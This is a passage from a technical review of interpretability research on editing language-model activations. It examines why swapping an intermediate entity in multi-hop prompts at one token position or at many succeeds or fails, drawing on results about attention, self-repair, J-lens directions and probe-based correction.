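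*AlignSAE* also includes one-hop questions, which ask for a single fact about a person, such as their university. The edit there steers the model toward another fact about the same person, such as their major. The results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that attention to the unedited question is enough to defeat an edit. The one-hop edits succeeded in about 85% of cases, even though the words of the question, including those that name the relation, kept their original content. Two-hop questions may be harder to redirect because Yang and colleagues accompany each one with short sentences that state its two facts, and these name the original answer. For a question whose answer is Gerald, one of the sentences is "Gerald and Dominic are best pals." If such sentences are in the prompt at test time, as the description suggests, the last position can attend to "Gerald" in several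 unedited places in every layer. The sentences also don't seem to include the fact that the swapped relation would need. If so, the model would have to recall the target answer from its weights while the prompt kept supplying the original one, and even a perfect edit of the relation might fail.

### When the attention weights respond

The voting example assumes that only two answers compete, that effects add up linearly and that the attention weights stay fixed. With more than two answers, an edit can weaken "Austin" without giving "Sacramento" enough support to win, and a third city may win instead. The attention weights may not stay fixed either, because an edit to the residual stream can change them.

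A head sets its weights by comparing a query vector $q$ from the reading position with a key vector $k_j$ from each position it can read, and then applying a softmax to the scores. Luo and colleagues worked out what happens when someone adds a multiple of a direction $r$ to the query:

$$\tilde s_j = \frac{(q + \lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = s_j + \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the edit adds the same term to every position's score, the attention weights don't change, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Otherwise, attention shifts toward the positions whose keys align with $r$. The analysis covers edits to the query alone to isolate this effect, since an edit to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and the MLP's output together.

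It is easy to add this to the voting example. If the edit raises the scores of the edited positions by $\delta$ relative to the rest, the softmax multiplies their relative weight by $e^{\delta}$, and the condition becomes

$$s > e^{-\delta}\,\frac{1-a_S}{a_S}$$

When one position out of five is edited, a $\delta$ of 1 lowers the threshold from 4 to about 1.5, and a $\delta$ of −1 raises it to about 10.9. A modest change in the scores, in either direction, can therefore matter as much as editing a second position.

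In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that almost the entire effect of an edit went through the attention weights. They used Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same block of layers several times in a row. The prompts describe people passing a letter, and the model has to name who holds it after a given number of transfers. After light fine-tuning, they froze the model and trained a linear map that edits the vectors at all positions between runs of the block. On 256 questions with eight transfers, the model got none right without the map and 251 with it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the edited run into the unedited one, it got 248 right. Putting the unedited patterns into the edited run brought the score back to zero, and copying only the values had no effect. The same patch worked less well in their smaller models, which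 follow paths through a graph, raising accuracy from 39% to 62%.

Moving attention works in this task because the prompt contains the right answer, so the heads only have to read a different sentence. In the Dallas prompt, however, no unedited position represents California. Shifting attention between positions that support "Austin" doesn't change the total support for it, and only a shift toward the edited position helps. Attention weights also don't always matter this much. In one case of steering a model's refusals, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that freezing the weights made little difference, while freezing the values did a lot of damage.

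An experimenter can freeze the attention weights to test whether a swap failed because the edit changed them. This means running the prompt without the edit, saving the weights, and using them in the edited run. If the swap now succeeds, the edit had been shifting attention away from the edited position. If the result stays the same, the fixed-weight calculation is a fair approximation for that prompt.

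### Why a stronger edit is a poor remedy

According to the voting example, a single edit can always win if $s$ is large enough. In a real transformer, though, each layer normalizes a vector before reading it, which means rescaling it to a standard size. As the strength of an added direction grows, the layers above see less and less of anything else:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h + \alpha v) \to \mathrm{norm}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

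This limits the signal that a later head can read from the edited position. If the limit is below the threshold for changing the answer, no edit strength will change it. As the edit gets stronger, the rest of the vector shrinks toward zero, including any information about the person or place in question. That may be why a strong edit in *AlignSAE* produced a major, as intended, but the wrong one.

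Measurements by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest where the linear approximation fails. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons along a scale $\lambda$, from 1 (the normal value) to −1 (the value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value), and beyond. Between 1 and −1, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. A line fitted to three points predicted the points between them with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Past −1, the response leveled off. In the voting example, $s$ plays the role of $-\lambda$, so a single edit among five positions would need $\lambda$ below −4, far outside the range where they found a nearly linear response. They studied only this task, but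 there is little reason to expect a model to behave more predictably in states it never reaches on its own.

In *AlignSAE*, the best edit strength was about 2 for one-hop questions and about 50 for two-hop questions. One-hop success fell from 0.85 to 0.23 at a strength of 10. The higher strength for two-hop questions fits the idea that those edits have more opposing content to overcome, but the evidence is weak. The two tests used separately trained SAEs, and the strength multiplies a direction whose length may differ between them, so a strength of 50 in one could be a smaller edit than 10 in the other.

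### Five explanations for one failed swap

Support from unedited positions is only one reason why the model may still say "Austin" after someone edits Texas. Each of the others has an experiment that can separate it from the rest:

| Why the edit fails | Experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other positions still supply the original content | Edit more positions in the same layer, at the same strength | Success rises with the edited share of the attention weight |
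| The model had already read the content | Move the edit to lower layers at the same position | The edit works lower down |
| A direct path skips $e_2$ | Change $e_1$ and hold $e_2$ at its original value | The answer follows $e_1$ |
| Later layers don't use the edited direction | Replace the whole vector in the same cell | The replacement redirects the answer and the smaller edit doesn't |
| Later components compensate | Hold those components at their unedited outputs and repeat the edit | The edit works only while they are held |

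Failures caused by editing too late are the easiest to diagnose, and they do happen, as swaps at the extra positions of latent chain-of-thought models showed. One can also check for them without editing $e_2$, by blocking attention to the chosen position in all layers above the planned edit. If the model still answers "Austin" with the same confidence, those layers weren't relying on that position, and an edit there had little chance of changing the answer. This check doesn't apply to an edit in the last column, which carries its own content upward without attention, so one has to compare layers instead. A sweep can also start too low, where the model has yet to compute $e_2$ and will overwrite the edit with Texas.

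The test for a direct path is harder because changing Dallas to Oakland normally also changes the state from Texas to California. Path patching is the closest available tool. Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything above it, whereas path patching sends it to a single target, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. This shows whether one component affects another directly or through a third. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete a sentence, used path patching in two steps. First, it changed the sending component, froze the other attention heads at their original outputs so the change couldn't pass through them, and recorded the resulting activation at the receiver. Then it ran the original prompt again and inserted only that recorded activation.

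*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes this by giving each path through the network its own copy of the input. One could feed "Dallas" to the paths that run through the cell where the model holds the state, and "Oakland" to all the others. If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the model has a route around that cell. The route might still use $e_2$, though, because the last position could work out California for itself. Since paths are defined by where information travels, ruling this out also requires removing the direction that represents the state along the way, which is only as reliable as the tool that found the direction. Existing evidence for direct recall has a similar gap. For example, Liu and colleagues cite answers that survive the removal of the first fact, but the model may have had another copy of that fact.

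Replacing the whole vector is the natural comparison for testing whether later layers use a direction, provided the replacement happens above the layers that do the first hop. Otherwise the model may recompute the state from the new city. Ahmad and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't require running the model. They measured how closely the direction that a neuron writes aligns with the weights through which later components read the residual stream. Across 81 later components in the four models, closer alignment was associated with a stronger measured effect (a rank correlation of 0.73). The alignment is useful only for ranking candidates, since it doesn't give the sign or exact size of an effect and leaves out routes that pass through other components.

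### Self-repair

The remaining cause is self-repair, or the Hydra effect, in which later components compensate for the edit. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that when researchers disabled the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 Small, other heads took over part of the job. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce support for the top answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the support that the answer had lost.

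Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The logit is the model's score for the correct next token, and DE is the head's direct effect on it, or what the head adds without help from later components. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The researchers found self-repair in many later layers across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single mechanism. Some of it comes from normalization rather than a response by any component. Removing a head's output often makes the final vector shorter, and normalization then scales up what is left. This scaling alone made up for very roughly 30% of a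 head's direct effect.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair was there all along. Suppose that one component adds $x$ to an answer's score and a later one, reading the first, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$, although nothing has switched on to help. They found that a later component's contribution to the verdict follows

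$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where a negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight that opposes the signal even in the unedited model. Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on only after damage. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's tests.

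These experiments mostly remove or replace a contribution to the final answer, and none swaps an intermediate entity. Rushing and Nanda's formula doesn't carry over directly because an edit at "Dallas" has no direct effect on the output to use for comparison. Freezing every later component wouldn't work either, since it would also freeze the second hop. An experimenter would have to find components whose outputs shift back toward "Austin" after the edit, freeze only those, and test on new prompts whether the swap succeeds more often than it does with random components frozen. Rushing and Nanda also advise keeping the normalization factor fixed and avoiding edits that set activations to zero, because unnatural model states may produce misleading signs of repair.

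The two accounts do make different predictions about swaps. If later components respond to a change by restoring a fraction $c$ of it, the vote total becomes

$$1 - (1-c)(1+s)\,a_S$$

With $c = 0.7$, editing one of five positions requires an $s$ above 15.7 instead of 4, and editing all five requires an $s$ above 2.3, so a perfect swap at every position would fail. If counterweights instead shrink the original and swapped signals by the same proportion, the thresholds stay the same, and a perfect swap at every position would still produce "Sacramento", but with a smaller margin.

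## Does editing every position work where editing one fails?

If unedited positions preserve the original answer, making the same edit at more positions should change the answer more often. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested this on tasks simpler than multi-hop questions. Each prompt contains five worked examples, such as "cat" paired with "CAT", followed by a new word. The model has to infer the task from the examples and apply it to the new word.

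### Adding positions to the same edit

The eight tasks included capitalizing a word, repeating it and giving its antonym. Cheng and Zhang tried to move a task from one prompt into another. They ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on ten prompts for the first task and averaged the activations at each position. They then pasted those averages into a prompt for the second task. The edit succeeds if the model performs the first task on the new word. For example, if they paste capitalization into a prompt whose examples repeat a word, the model should answer "cat" with "CAT" instead of "cat cat".

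A classifier that picks the task whose average vector is nearest could decode the task from a single vector. It was right every time at the last token of the final example, and up to 83% of the time at the first token of the new word. But replacing the vector at either position didn't transfer the task in any of the 28 layers. Setting the vector at the last example token to zero or to random values in layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%, so the model didn't depend on that vector.

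Replacing more positions had a large effect when capitalization went into a repetition prompt:

| Positions replaced in layer 8 | Success |
|---|---|
| The final example only | 0% |
| The inputs of all five examples | 0% |
| The outputs of all five examples | 94% |
| All tokens of all five examples | 96% |

Replacing one to three output positions had no effect, replacing ten succeeded 10% of the time, and replacing all of them succeeded about 90% of the time. The voting example predicts this sharp jump when many positions support the original task about equally, because the edit succeeds only once the edited positions receive most of the attention weight.

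However, the table covers one of 56 task pairs, and replacing every example output in layer 8 also failed for most of them. Across all pairs, this edit succeeded 16.7% of the time on average. Forty pairs stayed below 10%, and only seven reached 50%.

Timing may explain some of those failures. Cheng and Zhang made the broader edits in layers 8, 12, 14 and 16, and success fell to nearly zero by layer 16. Layer 8 was the lowest they tried, and by then the columns for the new word may already have picked up the original task. The averaging may also have contributed. The ten prompts contain different words, so their average blurs the words and mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the format of the outputs. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the edit transfers format. Moving from "word word" to "word, word" succeeded 90% of the time, but adding a period after a capitalized word reduced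 success to zero, though the task was otherwise the same.

Their controls support a similar reading. Activations from a random source and noise of matching size never transferred the task. The result for pasting the correct activations into shuffled positions is 0% in the text but 55% in the results table for capitalization into repetition, compared with 95% in the right order. If the table is correct, the model needs a large amount of the new content, but where each piece sits matters much less.

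The negative result is also narrower than the paper's title. Cheng and Zhang edited two positions singly, and neither was the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Earlier work on task vectors, which they cite, took a vector that represents a whole task and applied it to new prompts. The two findings need not conflict, because if the receiving prompt contains no examples, there is no competing task for a single vector to override. Each of Cheng and Zhang's receiving prompts contained five examples of a different task.

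### Swapping the intermediate entity everywhere

The largest set of two-hop swaps comes from Anthropic's global-workspace paper, and all of them cover every token position. They use directions from the J-lens, which averages the effect of small changes to a vector on the top layer. Written out for the vector $h_{\ell,p}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, with $L$ as the top layer, the lens matrix is

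$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{p}\ \sum_{q \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,q}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}$$

In any one prompt, the derivative mixes the general effect of a vector with the particular use the model makes of it there. As Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, explain, the averaging is meant to isolate the general effect. The direction for a word $w$ is then

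$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the output matrix $W_U$ that scores $w$. Of all the directions in which one could move the vector, this one raises the averaged score for $w$ fastest. Because the sum includes later positions, the direction can stand for something the model will use further on and isn't about to say. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found that a word's J-lens direction has little in common with its logit-lens direction until near the top. The average cosine between them was 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, where 1 means the same direction.

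According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the lens works only on single tokens, so a high score for "photo" could reflect "photoperiodism" or another word that starts the same way. The lens is also most informative in the intermediate layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For an old word $o$ and a new word $n$, present in amounts $c_o$ and $c_n$, the coordinate swap changes the vector by

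$$h' - h = (c_o - c_n)\,(v_n - v_o)$$

If a vector contains neither word, both amounts are near zero and the swap barely changes it. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model can't infer a spider before it has read "spins", so swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position mainly affects the last few. The experimenter doesn't need to know which positions the model uses, but also can't tell from a successful swap whether the edit was needed at several positions or just one.

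Anthropic's researchers make these swaps over a range of layers as well as at all positions. They describe the swaps as clamped, which presumably means that they hold the two amounts at their swapped values, because exchanging the amounts again in the next layer would undo the first swap. Clamping also prevents later layers from restoring the original amounts.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". In another test, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line was "The soldier marched into the night". Swapping its planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. In a third test, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" made it answer with the Chinese word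 for "long".

The swap replaced the true intermediate entity with a random one from the same category. On 50 two-hop prompts, it succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two), so the difference between the models may be noise.

These rates are far above the 8% or less in *AlignSAE*, but the experiments differ in much more than the number of positions edited. The Claude models are much larger than GPT-2. Anthropic's researchers changed the intermediate entity, while Yang and colleagues changed the relation, and the two teams used different tools to find the directions. Editing more positions may therefore explain much of the gap or very little of it.

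Leftover copies of "spider" along the same direction can't explain why 30% to 46% of swaps failed, because every position was edited. The model may have used a direct path from the prompt to the answer, or it may have represented the animal partly along other directions. Some of the swaps may also have been too weak. In a related experiment, Anthropic's researchers swapped an entity named in the prompt, such as France for China in "the capital of France is", again at every position. The target answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength, so nearly half still failed.

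Getting from France to its capital takes only one fact, yet one-hop edits like this worked in 76 of 192 cases (40%), which is lower than any of the two-hop rates. This comparison is loose, because the one-hop set also includes months, animals and number words, and number words swapped especially poorly. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a second hop always makes an edit harder. In *AlignSAE*, by contrast, one-hop edits worked about ten times as often as two-hop edits.

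### Is the edit changing the intermediate entity or the answer?

A swap at all positions includes the last one, so it could be directly adding part of the answer. For example, the direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", and the model would then produce the right number without looking up how many legs an ant has.

To test this, Anthropic's researchers compared swapping the intermediate entity with swapping the answer over different ranges of layers. If the entity swap worked only by bringing in a piece of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the entity swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which is good evidence that later layers still had to turn the new entity into an answer. The measurement uses only successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't explain the failures.

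They also tested whether the J-lens directions matter or whether any direction for the entity would do. For 90 two-hop prompts, they split a probe for the intermediate entity into a combination of 25 J-lens directions, which they call its J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component usually explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but it carried most of the effect:

| What they swapped | Target answer on top |
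|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two entities | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space component in later layers, since blocking that change removed most of the remainder's effect.

Editing every position therefore does not guarantee success. The remainder contains most of what distinguishes one entity from another in these activations, yet swapping it failed to make the target answer the model's top answer in 72% of trials. The result also depends on the task. Swapping the model's representation of a passage's language changed its answers about that language but not the language in which it continued the passage.

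### The Dallas edit, with many features and with one cell

Lindsey and colleagues made the original Texas-to-California edit with a different tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces a model's MLP neurons with 30 million sparsely active features that are easier to label. They grouped the features that seemed to represent Texas in the Dallas prompt, and found a matching California group by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then set the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal activity and switched on the California features, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't American states also worked but needed a stronger edit, possibly because they fit the rest of the computation less naturally.

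This edit covers more than a single cell because it changes groups of features in all layers up to a chosen one, holding everything below that layer at its edited value. The method therefore guarantees some of the agreement between the predicted and observed effects, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the change in the model's output as the most important evidence. They present their examples as successful case studies and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The Dallas edit shows that redirection is possible in this model, but it gives no success rate to compare with 54% or 70%.

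Zahedi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it with J-lens directions and a much smaller edit, at one token in one layer. When they swapped the state at the city token, the model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. For cities outside the US, they swapped the country instead, and the model answered with the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. At the last token, the same swaps succeeded for at most 8% of American pairs and 22% of the others, even though the J-lens could read the state there.

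A single-position edit can therefore redirect two-hop reasoning reliably, and here it did so more often than the all-position swaps did on the Claude models. That doesn't mean editing fewer positions works better, because Zahedi and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, and every intermediate entity was a state or country, which models handle best. They also chose the best layer and used a strength of 4. But the result does rule out the claim that attention to unedited positions always prevents a single-position edit from working.

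They also tested one-hop questions, making the swap at the named entity. The swap succeeded for 73% of country–capital pairs and 45% of product–company pairs, again lower than the two-hop rates. But they used half the edit strength and a different prompt format for the one-hop questions, so the difference may not be due to the number of hops.

### Editing one concept or two

Huang and Wang tested longer chains in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed it a national flag and asked for the country's capital or for something connected with that capital, such as its region. They call the capital question one-hop because they count from the country. If recognizing the flag counts as a hop, the question has the same two-hop structure as the Dallas prompt, going from the flag to Canada and then from Canada to Ottawa. Asking for Ottawa's region adds a third hop.

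Swapping only the two country names, as in the global-workspace paper, changed "Canada" to "Australia" when the question was about the country, but the answer stayed "Ottawa" when the question was about the capital. The way the swap was repeated may have contributed to this. The formula exchanges the current amounts in every edited layer, so taken literally, each exchange would partly undo the one before it.

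They had more success with sets of J-lens directions that include related words, such as "maple" for Canada. Their edit removes the part of the vector that lies along any direction in the set and replaces it with the corresponding part from a run with another flag:

$$h' = (I - P)\,h + P\,h_{\text{target}}$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions for both countries. This edit redirected nearly every capital question with as few as five directions per country, chosen to match the model's own activations. A set of roughly eight directions per country, based on different forms of the country's name, redirected fewer than half. Both sets covered the same positions and layers, so the choice of directions alone made the difference.

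For the longer chain, Huang and Wang compared editing the country alone with editing both the country and its capital in 40 cases. Changing Canada to Greece turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". Changing Denmark to Jamaica in a question about an airport code turned "CPH" into "SIN" instead of the target, "KIN". Editing both concepts gave the target answer more often than editing the country alone, whichever set of directions they used.

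One explanation is that the model may still represent Ottawa after the country is edited, and the second edit removes this leftover support for the original answer. This would resemble the all-position hypothesis, except that the leftover support would come from a second concept instead of other positions. But the second edit also supplies Athens directly, so the model only has to find the region that contains it. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence that changing the country redirected the whole chain.

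The number of layers edited also mattered. In tests on 50 pairs of flags, Huang and Wang edited three, five or nine consecutive layers. When the model only had to name the country, all three options had similarly high success rates in the later layers. When it had to name the capital, editing more layers still worked clearly better, even near the top of the network.

They don't state which token positions they edited. Their definition of a related edit uses the vector at "the last position of the current prefix", which suggests that they edited the newest position at each step of the answer. If so, these are edits to one position across many layers, and they succeeded even though the model could still attend to unedited image positions. Replacing the whole vector reached the target every time, but that result is close to guaranteed because they edited every decoder layer, including the top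 one. Putting the full target vector there at the answering position directly produces the target's output.

Huang and Wang also tested how much support for the answer lay outside the edited directions. They replaced the flag with a plain grey image, so the model couldn't name the right capital, and then added the country component from the original run. With 35 directions, this recovered about 85% of the answers. They also removed the component from runs with the real flag. Adding the component restored the answer and removing it eliminated the answer in only 15% of cases. In most cases, then, the component could supply the answer when there was no competing country, but the model could also answer without it. An edit that leaves the other sources of the answer in place has to overcome them.

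### The missing comparison

The experiments differ in so many ways that their success rates don't isolate the effect of adding positions:

| Study | Positions edited | Layers edited | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Zhang | One, then all example outputs | One | 0%, then 94% for one task pair |
| Global-workspace paper | All | A range | 54% to 70% on two-hop prompts |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Those of the chosen features | Up to a chosen layer | Individual examples |
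| Zahedi and colleagues | One, at the city | One | 92% and 98% on two-hop prompts |
| Huang and Wang | Probably the newest | All | Higher with two concepts edited than with one |

Other groups have found that similar edits affect answers in different models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the J-lens to concepts that take up several tokens, such as "black hole", using 2,400 multi-hop prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Swapping these concepts shifted answers toward those associated with the replacements, a weaker result than making the target the model's top answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that edits caused predictable, concept-specific changes in models that run the same layers repeatedly. In one of these models, a lens aimed at the final output produced mostly punctuation in the early loops, so the researchers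 first had to fit a family of lenses with different targets. These results support using J-lens directions for editing, but they don't show how many positions an edit needs to cover.

No published study appears to vary both the number of edited positions and the number of hops in one model. Cheng and Zhang vary the number of positions but don't use chained facts. Zahedi and colleagues test one-hop and two-hop questions but make each swap at a single position. The global-workspace paper also has both kinds of question, but it makes its two-hop swaps and its swaps of named entities, such as France, at every position.

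A good starting point for testing this would be to extend the Gemma experiment by swapping Texas for California at "Dallas", at "is", at both, and at every position, with the same layers and strength each time. A matching one-hop prompt, "the capital of Texas is", would show whether the second hop makes the additional positions more important. If single-position edits fail because the other positions are unedited, success on the two-hop prompts should rise as the edit covers more positions. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be a direct path or a poor choice of direction.

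Even a clear result wouldn't explain what happened in *AlignSAE*, where the edit changed the relation and the prompt may have contained sentences that name the original answer. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on that model with and without those sentences.

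## When is an edit at one position enough?

Zahedi and colleagues' two-hop swaps at the city token and the one-hop swaps in *AlignSAE* usually succeeded, although each changed only one position. In-context binding tasks provide the most direct evidence on what makes a position suitable. Their prompts state which items go together, so the experimenter knows exactly what the model has to retrieve and can test whether a particular cell controls it. Most of these tasks need only one lookup, so they provide less evidence about multi-hop reasoning.

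### Correcting an answer at the last token

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list that pairs nouns with action words, called obligations. Filler tokens follow the list, and then a query such as "The task for [noun] is:". The pairs change at random on every trial, so the model can't know the answer from its training data.

Models often get this wrong. On some of the failed trials, a linear probe applied to the last token of the query still recovers the correct obligation, which Ravulapalli and colleagues call a legible failure. With eight pairs in the list, the probe was right on a median of 29% of the trials the model got wrong, across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for a random choice from the list. To rule out that the probe was just returning the most recent obligation, they changed only the noun in the query. The probe's output changed to match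 the new noun more often than chance in 15 of 16 models.

They then used the probe's output to correct the model. If the model names obligation $e$ and the probe decodes $\hat c$, the edit at the last token is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector for obligation $c$ in the training trials. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the original one. When the probe and the model agree, the edit is zero. The correct answer plays no part in choosing this decoded target, so a misreading by the probe can make the edit fail. For comparison, they also aimed the edit at the correct obligation (the gold target), which removes the probe's errors and shows how much control the cell has. A third version added a random vector of the same length.

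These tests used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each edit corrected:

| Model | Layer edited | Decoded target | Gold target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15 of 32 | 65% | 88% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22 of 32 | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 of 28 | 31% | 94% | 5% |
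| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 of 28 | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 14 of 32 | 10% | 18% | 2% |

In two other models, the gold target corrected every wrong answer, though there were few to correct. One cell therefore had nearly complete control in six of the eight models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe was the main obstacle, since editing the same cell worked well with the right target. In DeepSeek-Coder, the edit usually failed even with the right target.

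The choice of layer may explain DeepSeek-Coder's result. Ravulapalli and colleagues edited layer 14, where the probe did best on failed trials, but that isn't necessarily where an edit has the most effect. In their eight-pair test, they had read this model at layer 29 or 30, and the probe was right on only 14% of failures. Because the signal was so weak, the choice of layer 14 may be close to arbitrary, and the binding may not have reached the last token by that layer. Strengthening the edit by raising $\alpha$ to 2 reduced the overall gain in accuracy from 4 percentage points to 1.5, and the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct from 86% to 46%.

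Writing the decoded obligation into the prompt before the query raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 28% to 69%, so the model can use the information when it appears as ordinary text. But this gain is surprisingly large given how rarely the probe was right on failures in the eight-pair test.

An independent re-implementation, which used one fixed site instead of choosing one for each model, found a similar split between models. On four Pythia models, edits using the decoded target corrected 24.5% to 59.3% of failed trials, compared with 7.3% to 13.6% for random directions. On four small models from other families, edits using the decoded target corrected at most 18.9%. Even the gold target corrected only 13.0% to 37.8% on those models, so a better probe would still have left most failures uncorrected.

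These results support the claim that one cell can control an answer, but they are weaker evidence that it can redirect reasoning. The vector $\mu_c$ comes from the position where the model is about to name $c$, so adding it may partly insert the answer directly, like adding the direction for "Sacramento" at the end of the Dallas prompt. This is a bigger concern in high layers, so the result at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B is more informative than the one at layer 30 of 32 in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that rarely failed.

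This edit is also easier than changing Texas to California, because the model's original answer is wrong and the list in the prompt supports the gold target. Some of the unedited positions therefore already favor the new answer. The edit was harder when the probe misread a binding that the model had answered correctly, because it then pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The eight models lost between 3% and 36% of their correct answers this way, so editing one cell can sometimes override an answer that the prompt supports. These losses aren't a success rate, though, because trials where the probe and the model agreed were not edited.

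### Failed corrections at the same position

Two other studies steered at the last token and had much less success. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. They took the difference between a model's average activations for wrong and right answers and added multiples of it at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where their probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction, and none corrected a single answer in any model.

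In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model missed 79 of these hazards, yet a probe on its activations ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. They then steered the last token along the difference between detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and lost 4 of the 65 original detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and lost 5, while a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7.

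Ravulapalli and colleagues say both studies differ from theirs in the task, the site and the kind of direction, and they didn't test their method on either task. The sites differ less than this suggests, because all three teams edited the last token in one layer. The direction seems to matter more. Ravulapalli and colleagues' edit points toward a particular word on each trial. Roy and colleagues used the same direction for every question, so it can't specify which author or city is correct. Their edit could help only if the model already represented the right answer and a general signal kept it from using that answer. This seems unlikely for many of the questions, because GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of them correctly.

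Roy and colleagues also tried the edit in the final layer, where the vector fully determines the next token and therefore the first word of the answer. The edit still corrected nothing, so a suitable site is not enough on its own. Lack of control over the first word can't explain the failure, so the remaining explanations are the edit's direction, its strength or the rest of the answer.

Basu and colleagues' study has a different mismatch. Their probe used an average of the activations at all input positions, while their steering changed only the activations at the last position. The probe's high score therefore doesn't show that information about the hazard had reached the last token. The model might represent a dangerous drug interaction at the names of the drugs and never move all of that information to the last token.

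They also acknowledge that their keyword search overlooked many suitable warnings, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%. This implies that about 40 of the 79 misses were not real misses, so the 24% correction rate is a poor measure of how many real errors the edit could fix.

In another test, Basu and colleagues set 20 hazard-associated SAE features at layer 14 to their typical values for detected hazards. This corrected no missed hazards and caused no new misses. They suggest that later layers compensated. But changing random features had no effect either, and an average of 1,455 features were active at each token, so the edit may have been too small to matter. Replacing the whole vector at that layer would have helped distinguish these explanations.

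### How models find a bound item

Choosing a better site requires knowing how the model retrieves an item from the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model links a person to a country with tags called binding IDs. Besides swapping these tags, they tested whether the model retrieves each item from a single position. They replaced the activations at a country's token, in all layers, with those from a passage about a different country. They also kept the activations of the later names and countries at their original values, so the change couldn't spread through them. The model then gave the new country for the person paired with the original one, and its answer about the other person didn't change.

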